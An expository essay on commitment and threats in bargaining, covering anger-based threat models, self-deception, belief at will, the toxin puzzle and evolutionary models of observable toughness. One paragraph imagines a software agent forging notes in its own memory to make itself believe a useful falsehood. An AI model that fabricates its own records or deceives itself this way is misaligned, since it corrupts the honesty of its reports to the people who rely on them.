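Once the seller refuses, the buyer can no longer believe that she will give in, but having believed it may still change how the buyer acts. Dufwenberg and colleagues based a theory of threats on this possibility. In one of their games, the first player chooses between a split that gives her $7 and the second player $13, and a grab that would give her $17 and him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money accepts, so his threat to punish is empty.

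In their model, he is frustrated by the gap between what he expected just before her move and the best he can still get after it. If he expected $13 and can now get only $3, his frustration is 10. Frustration makes him angry, and anger makes her gain unpleasant to him. His satisfaction with an outcome is

his money − θ × frustration × her money,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. Accepting is therefore worth 3 − 170θ to him, and punishing is worth nothing. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would feel no frustration and would take the $3 however hot-tempered he was.

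Making a threat can therefore give the threatener part of the motive to carry it out. If he threatens to punish and thinks that she believes him, he expects to receive $13, so he would be angry enough to punish if she grabbed. Without the threat, both might expect her to grab, and then he would accept it calmly. The model allows either pattern, with both players' expectations correct in each. He need not deceive himself, because his belief that she will give in is true as long as the threat works. If she grabs anyway, his disappointment gives him a motive to punish.

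The belief is not enough without the temper, since he always takes the money when θ is zero. The worse the offer, the less temper he needs to refuse it. In the house example, suppose again that the seller would accept $16,000 and the buyer was sure of it. By the same formula, he would need six times the temper to refuse $17,000 that he would need to refuse $18,000, and less than a quarter of the $18,000 level to refuse $19,000. Most people will not walk out over a small disappointment when the bargain is still good.

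The timing of a threat also matters. When Dufwenberg and colleagues add threats to the model, they let expectations reset after each move, so a buyer who already expects bad news feels no frustration when it arrives. If they are right, a seller who hints for a week that she will not go below $18,000 will face a calmer buyer than one who announces it without warning.

An experiment to test the theory let some participants send free-form messages to their opponents and gave others no chance to communicate. In the sessions with messages, players reported what they expected before and after a message, and what they planned to do. Threats changed both players' beliefs and expected payoffs, deterred opponents from taking advantage, and led to more punishment at the punisher's own expense. The increase in punishment is important because threats that were only cheap talk might fool opponents, but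 should not make people more willing to give up money afterwards. The increase does not by itself prove that anger was the cause, since a person might also punish because he dislikes going back on his word. The anger theory does, however, predict the shift in expectations.

### Emotions that need no false belief

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in 1987, and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that many emotions evolved because they commit people to a course of action and show others that they are committed. Collins (2012) summarises the mechanism in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*: guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

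An angry buyer may know that no bet exists, that the bank would lend him the money and that he would be $2,000 better off paying, and still prefer to leave. He has no false belief for the seller to correct. A reviewer of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books gave an example from the boycott of South Africa. Even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that the boycott would not help end apartheid, the reviewer might still not buy a South African melon, simply from not wanting to. Similarly, Reed and DeScioli (2017) note in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* that people feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it has been sterilised.

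Anger can rest on a mistake. A buyer who walks out because he thinks the seller insulted him may come back if he learns that he misheard. In the model by Dufwenberg and colleagues, anger also depends on a belief, but the buyer becomes angry when his earlier belief is corrected.

A strong feeling supports a threat only if it depends on what the other person does. *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) distinguishes affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will towards a particular person, from passions, which respond to that person's actions. A buyer who has always loathed the seller might refuse to deal with her even at $16,000, so she has no reason to lower her price. She would have a reason if he would become angry only if she refused to lower it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) similarly argues that, in war, a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy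 only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies.

Hirshleifer added that such emotions can evolve only if they bring material gains, not just the satisfaction of acting on them, because emotional people compete with self-interested ones. The buyer's anger costs him $2,000 each time he refuses a price of $18,000, so he must make up those losses through lower prices from sellers who would rather not provoke him.

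Some philosophers and economists doubt the game theory behind this account. According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, Frank's theory is a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization," roughly the view that it can be rational to act on a disposition that benefits a person overall even when the particular act does not. The article considers other critics' objections to that idea devastating. The critics may be right that walking away in anger is irrational, but that would not make the buyer less likely to do it, and the seller cares about what the buyer is likely to do.

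Anger may not be enough to make a person carry out a threat when doing so would mean a large loss. Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions respond to what a person stands to gain and lose, so a starving hunter feels less fear of a dangerous animal. If anger works the same way, an angry buyer is more likely to carry out a threat that costs him $200 than one that costs him $20,000. Emotions also fade between the threat and the time to carry it out. But they can also outlast strong reasons to give in. Fessler and Quintelier point to hunger strikers, some of whom have starved to death for a political cause even though their reason to stop grew stronger every day.

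Experiments on angry faces concern the audience more than the angry person. In one that Reed and DeScioli describe, a participant proposed how to split a dollar with a responder, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Before making the offer, the participant read the responder's demand and watched a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, participants offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, which people would expect her to insist on anyway, her expression made no difference. So the anger made a doubtful threat more believable. But the responder was an actress whom the researchers had trained to show anger, and they had written her message. The result therefore supports the idea that anger persuades others, but it doesn't show whether anger commits the angry person to carrying out the threat.

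Another of their experiments does connect expressions with later conduct, though for promises rather than threats. Participants talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other than by cooperating. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles looked genuine or forced.

Writers on the subject also disagree about which motives count as emotional. In the introduction to a 2001 collection, *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse used "subjective commitment" for commitments that people keep because of their emotions and their concern for reputation. Fessler and Quintelier object that reputation lies outside the person, and they class its loss as an external cost. Their division is more useful for the buyer's case. If he refuses $18,000 for fear that other sellers will think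 him weak, he is responding to a penalty. If he is wrong because nobody else will ever hear the price, the seller can correct him, just as she could correct his belief in the bet, but she cannot do that if he refuses out of fury.

Schelling's chapter in the same collection lists several ways to commit oneself, including filing a lawsuit, taking a public position, gathering speed before an intersection and becoming obsessed. A person can decide to file a lawsuit, but people mostly don't choose to become obsessed or enraged. A bargainer who would profit from being furious may be calm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentioned that someone who lacks resolve can put the threat in the hands of those whose resolve is strongest. The calm bargainer could, for example, send a hot-tempered brother in his place.

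## Whether an agent can make itself believe

The buyer would gain by being certain that his $5,000 bet existed, or that he could never bring himself to pay $18,000. But he cannot acquire a belief just by knowing that it would be useful. If someone offered him $1,000 to believe that the house had a fifth bedroom, he could count the bedrooms again, but he would still find four and believe there were four. Philosophers disagree about whether this is only a fact about human psychology or a limit on any clear-headed agent. Some have found a similar limit on what an agent can intend.

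### Two paradoxes of self-deception

A seller who lies about a leaking roof knows about the leak and intends the buyer to believe there isn't one. On the traditional account of self-deception, one person is both deceiver and deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two paradoxes that follow. The static paradox concerns the person's state of mind, since a seller who deceives himself about the leak must believe, as deceiver, that the roof leaks and, as victim, that it doesn't. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, since he must carry out a plan to mislead himself while knowing the plan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, his awareness of the intention would interfere with its success.

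In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Davidson answered the static paradox by dividing the mind into parts. He argued that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as he never puts them together. The buyer may believe that there is a bet and also believe that there isn't, without believing that there both is and isn't one. The division requires only that one mental state cause another without being a reason for it. The parts don't have to be separate agents with their own plans. For example, the buyer's belief that he has no bet might alarm him, and the alarm might make him dwell on his lawyer's assurances until he believes he has one.

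Davidson's answer is less helpful for someone who wants to deceive himself on purpose, because that person would have to create the mental boundary himself and would know what he was using it to hide.

In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), the philosopher Alfred Mele argued that in most self-deception, what a person wants to be true affects how he gathers and weighs evidence, and he ends up with a false belief that he never set out to acquire. Mele denied that self-deception usually involves contradictory beliefs or a plan. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) describe a researcher who responds to a critical referee report by looking hard for signs that the referee has poor taste or a stake in a rival theory. This example fits Mele's account because the researcher need not first have concluded that the work was bad.

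This fits the experiments on persuasion, where people became biased without deciding to. But people are often biased towards what they would like to be true, and believing that may not commit them. The buyer would like the seller to give in, so he may well overestimate the chance that she will, but he will lose that belief when she refuses. He has less reason to want to owe someone $5,000. Needing to persuade others can also bias people, as it did the debaters, though only modestly in their case.

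### Deciding to believe

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that the obstacle is more than psychological. Beliefs aim at truth, so believing in the bet means taking it to be real. If the buyer could acquire this belief at will, as he can raise his arm, he could acquire it whether or not there was a bet, and he would know that he could. Afterwards, if he remembered what he had done, he would see that he had the belief only because he had chosen it, which is no evidence of a bet. He could then no longer regard it as a belief. Williams concluded that nobody could know that he had acquired any particular belief at will. He also doubted that a person could know he had such a power if he could never recognise when he had used it.

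*Acquiring Beliefs at Will* (1978) identifies the most important assumption in this argument, which is that someone who wills a belief in full consciousness, regardless of whether it is true, cannot afterwards be fully aware both that he holds it and that he acquired it at will. The assumption is open to doubt, because the buyer might will himself to believe in the bet and then find the signed contract in a drawer. He could then remember choosing the belief and still hold it, because he has evidence for it.

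Another reply to the argument is that an agent might forget choosing a belief. Someone might know that he sometimes chooses his beliefs but not know which ones he has chosen, just as a man can know that he talks in his sleep, because his wife has told him, without remembering doing it.

Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, argues that nothing rules out believing at will when the evidence on each side is equally strong, although most epistemologists think that nobody can believe at will. A buyer who thinks there is an even chance that his lawyer placed the bet may be in this position. If Roeber is right, the buyer could choose to believe that the lawyer placed it, and the most he would pay would fall from $17,500 to $16,000. His belief would be fragile, though, because any new evidence against it would make the two sides unequal.

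People can also control some of their beliefs by changing the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* contrasts imagining a pink elephant, which takes only an act of will, with turning on a light, which also requires a working circuit. Someone who wants to believe that the light is on can turn it on and look. The buyer can likewise come to believe that a bet exists by making one. Schelling's advice to make the claim true therefore also solves the problem of belief, but only for a buyer who can find someone to bet with.

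### The toxin puzzle

Intentions seem easier to choose than beliefs, since people form them all day, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes one that is hard to form. A billionaire offers a man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention, and if he does, the money will be in his bank account by 10 a.m. He is then free not to drink.

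The man at first expects to take the money and not drink the toxin. But if that is still his plan at midnight, he does not intend to drink it. He also can't plan to form the intention tonight and change his mind tomorrow, because someone who plans to change his mind doesn't have the intention. He would gladly suffer a day's illness for $1 million, but by the afternoon he will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill.

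His son suggests giving him a reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't, but the contract forbids outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the main facts of the situation. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and repeats that he will drink the toxin.

Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The man has good reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Kavka argues that reasons for action constrain what people can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form this intention just by deciding to.

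Kavka allows one exception. If the man were one of those strange people who take pride in never breaking promises to themselves, such a promise might help by giving him a reason to drink the toxin. Similarly, a buyer who would hate to be wrong about his own firmness has a reason to walk out.

### Intending to retaliate

The man with the toxin knows that the time to drink it will come, whereas a threatener hopes that he will never have to act. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) had already argued that this hope does not make the intention easier to form. He imagines a nation that can deter a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If its rival attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people.

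Kavka argues that forming the intention to retaliate would be right, because it would very likely prevent a catastrophe and the nation would then never have to retaliate. Yet a rational and morally good leader could not form it. A leader who did not accept that the moral reasons against retaliating were conclusive would not be good, and one who accepted this but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. Kavka calls the good leader a captive "in the prison of his own virtue." Such a leader could pledge to himself that he would retaliate, but that would only be trying to form the intention. A vengeful leader would have no such difficulty.

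The good leader could hand the decision to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. If he had neither, Kavka suggests, he might make himself into someone willing to retaliate. To do so, he would have to start a process, such as re-education, that he hoped would change his values. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

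One objection is that good people rarely succeed in corrupting themselves, so the leader would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that the leader can do both, bluffing during the re-education and continuing to bluff if it fails. Kavka also concedes that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations meet all his conditions.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) argues that if a leader made himself want revenge, retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense. He is answering the argument that to implant an intention in oneself, one must implant a desire that would motivate one to fulfil it, so retaliation would be rational because it would satisfy that desire. But the new desire, he says, would conflict with the rest of what the leader wants. The leader may still want foreign children to live, for example. Whether he is committed depends on which desire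 he would act on after an attack.

### Gauthier and Parfit on keeping to a threat

Gauthier, who developed constrained maximization, once defended a simpler solution. He argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. A leader who accepted this would expect to have good reason to retaliate, so he could simply decide to do so without corrupting himself.

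Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects to Gauthier's early view with a story about two men on a desert island who can see through each other's bluffs. The first tries to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, the second man should keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks it was rational for him to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational to die for a coconut.

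Parfit also discusses a father who takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that a robber cannot get him to open his safe by threatening his children. The robber sees him take it and knows that threats are now useless. While drugged, the father burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts is still irrational, even though it was in his interest to be in the state that made him do it.

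Gauthier later changed his mind about many threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers who would both gain from helping each other harvest. The one whose crops ripen first can get help only by sincerely promising to return it. Once his own crops are in, returning the help would only burden him, since he is about to retire to Florida. But even after returning it, he is better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone, so Gauthier thinks it rational to keep the promise. He also thinks it rational to drink the toxin, because $1 million and a day's illness are better than neither.

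If a buyer's threat fails and he walks away from a price of $18,000, he is $2,000 worse off than if he had made no threat and paid the $18,000. On Gauthier's later view, carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and a rational buyer who knows this cannot sincerely make it.

Gauthier allows that a rational agent can sincerely make threats as part of a policy. Suppose a dealer bids on ten such houses and always threatens to walk away above $16,000. If eight sellers give in, he gains $4,000 on each, or $32,000, and he walks away from the other two. Without the policy he would buy all ten at $18,000 and gain $20,000. Walking away from two houses costs him the $4,000 he would have gained on them, but the policy still leaves him $12,000 ahead. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make what he calls an "apocalyptic" threat, which would lose the agent more if carried out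 than the whole policy could ever gain.

Parfit's argument about rationality is stronger than Gauthier's. Gauthier argued that people would do better if they accepted his view of what is rational. Parfit replies by imagining a demon who rewards people for believing that no act is rational unless the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from holding this belief even though it is false.

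Even so, a dealer brought up to believe that a man must stand by his threats may walk away from $18,000, as an angry buyer may. A buyer who lacks this conviction has a harder task because, as Parfit points out, it is not easy to acquire a belief when the only reason for it is that having it would be in one's interests.

### Indirect routes

Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to begin by acting as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said. The method works slowly, if at all, but it does not require believing by an act of will. A buyer might similarly walk out of shops over small sums until he came to think of himself as someone who will walk away from a purchase.

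An agent could also control what comes to mind. Bénabou and Tirole mention people who linger over praise, spend time with those who remind them of their successes, or tear up a former lover's picture. They also cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which people who had to act self-deprecatingly later reported lower self-esteem than before, while those who had to show themselves off reported higher self-esteem. Rehearsing facts about themselves may have made those facts easier to remember.

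Arranged forgetting avoids the dynamic paradox by spreading the deception over time. Suppose the lawyer writes to say that he never placed the bet. The buyer reads the letter, puts it at the back of a cupboard and tries not to think about it. He knows what he is doing at the time, but he may not remember it when he meets the seller a month later, although he may still remember that he tends to hide such letters.

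### What an empty memory is worth

Bénabou and Tirole built a mathematical model of this kind of suspicion. Their main example is a person with weak willpower who wants his later self to persevere with a difficult project. Bad news about his ability might make his later self give up, so he has a motive to forget it. He can change his chance of remembering bad news, but he cannot invent memories. His later self knows he had this motive.

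Let q be the chance that there was no bad news in the first place, and let λ be the chance that he would remember bad news if there had been any. When he later remembers none, the probability that there really was none is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

If q is 0.5, 50 out of 100 people receive bad news. If λ is 0.2, 10 of them remember it and 40 forget. Of the 90 people who then remember no bad news, 50 never received any, so someone with no memory of bad news has about a 56% chance of having received none. If λ is 0.8, only 10 people forget, and the chance rises to 50 out of 60, or about 83%.

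The same arithmetic applies to the buyer. Suppose there was an even chance that his lawyer would place the bet, and that the lawyer would write to him only if he hadn't placed it. If the buyer remembers no letter, the formula gives his credence that the bet was placed, which determines the highest price he would pay.

| Chance of remembering a letter (λ) | Credence in the bet if he remembers none | Highest price he would pay |
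|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $17,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | about $17,220 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | $16,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | $16,000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | $16,000 |

Forgetting a letter raises a buyer's credence more if he rarely forgets letters. If he forgets four out of five, his credence rises only from 0.50 to 0.56. To refuse every price above $16,000, he must be someone who would remember at least three out of four, but then he will probably remember the letter he wants to forget.

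A habit of forgetting also keeps the buyer from trusting good news. Suppose the lawyer did place the bet, and the buyer forgets four letters out of five. The buyer remembers no letter but doesn't trust his memory, so he agrees to pay $17,000, loses the bet and ends up $2,000 worse off than if he had walked away.

A habit of forgetting bad news can sustain itself. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone who rarely forgets bad news trusts his memory, so hiding bad news from himself could make him badly overconfident, which gives him a reason not to. Someone who often forgets bad news already discounts his memory, so further forgetting is less dangerous. Otherwise similar people in the model can therefore settle into opposite habits, one always facing the truth and another always avoiding it.

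All this assumes that people allow for their own forgetting. In a variant of the model, Bénabou and Tirole multiply the term (1 − q)(1 − λ) by a number π, which is 1 for someone who allows for it fully and 0 for someone who doesn't suspect it. With q at 0.5 and λ at 0.2, a person halfway between (π = 0.5) has a credence of about 0.71, and a completely naive person is certain. A naive buyer could therefore commit himself by hiding the letter. But Bénabou and Tirole think complete naivety is implausible, because a person who keeps forgetting bad news will probably notice, or someone will tell him. Charles Darwin, for example, noticed that he forgot facts that went against his results more easily than favourable ones, so he made it a rule to write the unfavourable ones down at once.

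A software agent that can write to its own memory could go further than the buyer and invent a record. Suppose it writes "I have placed the bet" whenever it has, and 80% of the time when it hasn't. If the prior chance of a bet is 0.5, the agent should later have a credence of only 0.56 that the note is true, by the same formula with the chance of forgery in place of 1 − λ. The agent could try to delete every sign that it forges notes, but as long as it knows that it can write to its memory, it has some reason to suspect what it finds there. Developers who train a false statement into a model, or change its objective, may leave no note for the model to doubt.

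## When a changed belief or preference pays, and why it must be seen

Developers can give a software agent a preference it could never have talked itself into, and upbringing or natural selection can do the same for a person. But like the angry buyer, a buyer who would truly rather go home than pay $18,000 is better off only if his preference leads enough sellers to ask him for less. Economists have worked out when this happens, mostly by asking which beliefs and preferences would spread if people who benefited from theirs had more children or more imitators.

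### Ten units to divide

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of ten units. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose the offer must be a whole number of units, at least 1. An ordinary responder accepts any offer, because 1 is better than nothing. A tough responder rejects any offer below 5, perhaps out of the kind of anger Frank described.

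Suppose also that tough responders are rare. With probability p the proposer can tell which kind of responder she faces. Otherwise she learns nothing and offers 1. A tough responder gets 5 from a proposer who recognises him and nothing from one who doesn't, so he averages 5p. An ordinary responder gets 1 either way. Tough responders therefore do better on average than ordinary ones if p is greater than 0.2.

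The tough responder loses 1 unit each time he rejects an offer of 1, and if nobody could recognise him he would always end up with nothing. All his gains come from proposers who can see that he would reject 1 unit and so offer 5.

Once toughness is common, however, even a proposer who can't tell tough responders from ordinary ones does better to offer half. Let x be the share of responders who are tough. If she offers 1, she keeps 9 from each ordinary responder and nothing from each tough one, an average of 9(1 − x). If she offers 5, everyone accepts and she keeps 5, which is more than 9(1 − x) when x exceeds 4/9. Ordinary responders then benefit from the toughness of others, because they get 5 unless the proposer recognises them as ordinary.

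| Chance of recognition (p) | Tough responder, x below 4/9 | Ordinary responder, x below 4/9 | Tough responder, x above 4/9 | Ordinary responder, x above 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If p is 0.1, the outcome depends on the starting population. A few tough responders among ordinary ones would do badly and disappear, but a population that was already mostly tough would stay that way. If p is zero, tough and ordinary responders do equally well whenever the tough share is above 4/9, so that share can drift down. Once it fell below 4/9, proposers would go back to offering 1 and tough responders would die out.

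*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) reports a matching result for the ultimatum game: toughness dies out unless proposers can observe that a responder is committed to rejecting low offers. It also finds that toughness survives in a two-stage game in which the players make demands, and that they may waste almost everything they could have shared.

Being visibly tough has a drawback when proposers can choose their partners. A proposer keeps 9 when she deals with an ordinary responder and 5 when she deals with one she recognises as tough, so she would rather deal with the ordinary one. Visible commitment to a promise has the opposite effect. Suppose someone can give a trustee 3 units, which then double to 6. A trustee who cares only about money would keep all 6, so nobody gives him anything. A trustee who would hate to break a promise to return 4 ends up with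 2, and people with money to entrust will seek him out.

### Why a small distortion costs little

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a much more general result. Let Π(x, y) be a player's real payoff, where x is her own action and y is her opponent's. She doesn't maximise Π itself, but Π plus some distortion of degree t, such as spite, overconfidence or concern for status. At t = 0 there is no distortion. As t begins to move away from zero, her real payoff changes at the rate

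(∂Π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dt).

A player without a distortion has already chosen the best action for herself, so ∂Π/∂x is zero and a slight change in her action barely affects her payoff directly. That leaves (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dt), the effect of her opponent's response. Heifetz and his co-authors showed that this effect is not zero in almost every game and for almost every kind of distortion, so a small distortion in one direction or the other makes her better off. But if her opponent cannot perceive the distortion at all, dy/dt is zero and she gains nothing.

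One of their examples involves two competing firms. Suppose each firm's price is 15 minus its own output and minus half its rival's output, and production is free. Two owners who estimate their prices correctly each produce 6 units and earn 36. If one owner overestimates her price by 0.15, she produces 6.08. A rival who knows about her overconfidence cuts back to 5.98, which raises her earnings to about 36.054. If the rival does not know and still produces 6, she earns about 35.994, a loss just over a tenth the size of that gain.

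The theorem applies to games in which players can vary their actions by small amounts, so it does not cover the ten-unit game. A responder who is only slightly irritated by a low offer still accepts 1, so proposers have no reason to offer him more. They have a reason only if he is irritated enough to reject 1.

### How clearly others must see

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari with pioneering the "indirect evolutionary approach" to studying preferences in 1992. In this approach, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but selection favours preferences that bring material success. An altruist, for example, acts to help others, but altruism spreads only if altruists end up materially better off than other people. Models of this kind generally assume that people can observe one another's preferences at least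 in part.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya examined that assumption in 2007. As Heller and Mohlin report, they found that only efficient outcomes can be stable if people observe one another's preferences perfectly, or often enough. For example, suppose everyone in a population betrays everyone else in a prisoner's dilemma, and a few newcomers arrive who cooperate with people they recognise as sharing their preferences and betray everybody else. The newcomers do as well as anyone against the original population and better among themselves, so they spread. They lose this advantage if they cannot recognise one another. Several models show that when preferences are completely hidden, maximising one's own payoff is stable.

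How often people observe one another's preferences is distinct from how much each observation reveals. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by changing action alone. Dekel and colleagues found that even a very rare signal can destabilize such an equilibrium if it fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict equilibrium stable, however frequent it is.

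The threshold of 0.2 assumes that proposers never mistake an ordinary responder for a tough one. Suppose that, in the ten-unit example, one responder in 100 is tough, and half the tough ones clench their jaws before answering. A proposer who sees a clenched jaw should offer 5 only if the chance that the responder is tough is greater than 4/9. This requires clenching to be about 80 times as common among tough responders as among ordinary ones. If even one ordinary responder in 100 clenches his jaw, she should ignore the sign and offer 1, and every tough responder rejects the offer and gets nothing.

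This makes it hard for a rare disposition to get started through facial expressions, which are seldom that reliable. It also explains why a listener with no special knowledge of the speaker may be right to ignore sincerity. Where tough bargainers are common, much weaker signs are enough, since the proposer already half expects to meet one.

### When both sides become tough

A buyer might become a tougher bargainer by persuading himself that the item is worth less to him than it really is. According to Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, moderate toughness of this kind can take over a population if opponents observe and adjust to it.

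*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) illustrates the idea with a numerical example, scaled up here to the sale of a painting. The painting could be worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to the seller, and independently anything in that range to the buyer. Each knows only his or her own value. They submit sealed prices, which they shade enough that they trade only if the buyer values the painting at least $25,000 more than the seller does, which happens 28% of the time.

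While bargaining, the seller may come to feel that the painting is worth $10,000 more than she otherwise would, and the buyer may come to feel that it is worth $10,000 less. Each side knows how far the other's feelings have shifted. The formulas give these average gains, including meetings that end without a sale.

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is biased | $7,031 | $7,031 |
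| Only the seller is biased | $7,404 | $5,126 |
| Only the buyer is biased | $5,126 | $7,404 |
| Both are biased | $5,400 | $5,400 |

Each bargainer does better with the bias than without it, whatever the other side does. But when both have it, they trade only 18% of the time, and both end up poorer than two unbiased bargainers would. Selection can therefore spread a bias that leaves everyone worse off, because it favours people who do better than their neighbours.

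A buyer who undervalues the painting only while he is bargaining gets it for less and afterwards likes it as much as ever. He gains only because his bias is temporary, whereas Schelling's buyer would suffer a lasting loss if he moved his business away from the house.

### Stubborn beliefs about the other side

The painting's buyer is wrong about his own wants, whereas Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, studied people who are wrong about what their opponents will do. In their model, a player may have a distorted view of the opponent's strategy, and he chooses the best action given that view. A biased-belief equilibrium is, roughly, one in which neither player could actually do better with a different distortion.

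Suppose two people each write down how many of ten units they want. If the demands total ten or less, each gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. A man who is certain that his opponent will ask for 1 asks for 9. If she knows that nothing could change his mind, she does best to ask for 1. His belief then turns out to be true, although he would have held it whatever she did. Heller and Winter call such a player "strategically stubborn" and show that every game in their framework has an equilibrium with one stubborn player and one whose beliefs are accurate.

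Experience may strengthen such a belief, because the stubborn man keeps meeting opponents who ask for 1. In standard theory, people correct their mistakes as they learn, but Heller and Winter argue that learning can reinforce a bias when the bias changes other people's behaviour in its holder's favour.

Unlike the buyer who is sure that the seller will give in, the stubborn man writes down his demand without having seen his opponent's, so nothing contradicts his belief before he commits. The same belief would not help him as the responder in an ultimatum game, because he would already have seen the offer of 1, and no belief about the proposer makes rejecting it worth more.

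In a related result, Heller and Winter find that biased beliefs about opponents do not change the possible outcomes of games in which a player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a person who cares only about money betrays the other player whether he expects cooperation or betrayal. He might cooperate if his preferences changed. A false belief about a penalty, like the buyer's belief in his $5,000 bet, works more like a change in preferences, since it alters what he thinks each choice will bring him.

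A biased belief helps its holder only if he is committed to acting on it and the other side responds to the resulting behaviour. Heller and Winter assume this commitment without modelling how it arises. They suggest that lasting biases may come from reading one-sided newspapers, following an ideology or having a narcissistic personality. These sources also help others see the bias. For example, a neighbour can notice which newspaper a man reads. But a bargainer who could quietly drop his biased belief when his opponent resisted would lack the commitment that Heller and Winter assume.

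### Commitment seen through noise

A proposer who usually recognises a commitment may sometimes be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose a responder can pay 0.1 units to sign a contract that forces him to reject any offer below 5. The proposer then receives a report on whether he signed, which is 99% reliable. If she is certain that he will sign, she treats any contrary report as a mistake and offers 5. But then he could save the fee by not signing, so her certainty is unfounded. If she is certain that he won't sign, she dismisses any report that he has and offers 1. Signing would then cost him the fee as well as the 1 unit he could have accepted, so he doesn't sign. This is the only stable outcome in which neither of them acts at random, and the responder gets 1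 unit even though the proposer's information is 99% reliable.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium that comes close to what would happen with perfect observation. In the contract example, the responder signs about 98.8% of the time. The proposer offers 5 whenever the report says that he signed. When it says that he didn't, she offers 1 about 2.6% of the time and otherwise still offers 5.

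Because he occasionally fails to sign, she has reason to take a negative report seriously. Her rare low offers are just enough to stop him from always saving the fee by not signing. He averages about 4.9 units, almost exactly what he would get if she could see the contract herself.

Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people would reach. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed that, except in games with special payoffs, a game with slight noise has at least one outcome close to one that is possible without noise. But Schlag (2001) reports that players could end up with no advantage from moving first under almost all of a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, and found no support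 for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The experiment is a good reason not to conclude that commitments need perfect visibility. Bagwell's argument holds only if the proposer is so sure of what the responder will do that she ignores a report that is nearly always right, and few people are that sure. His argument is more useful as a warning about commitments that cost something and that a person can skip in private. This is less of a problem with a hot temper, because a person cannot switch it off for a day to save a fee.

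### Mimics

A responder could do better still by looking tough and accepting whatever he is offered. If this mimic shows the same signs as a tough responder, the proposer notices them with probability p and the mimic gets 5 units. When the proposer misses the signs, the mimic accepts the 1 unit that a tough responder would reject. He averages 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is more than the tough responder's 5p unless p is 1. With p at 0.5, the mimic averages 3 units and the tough responder 2.5.

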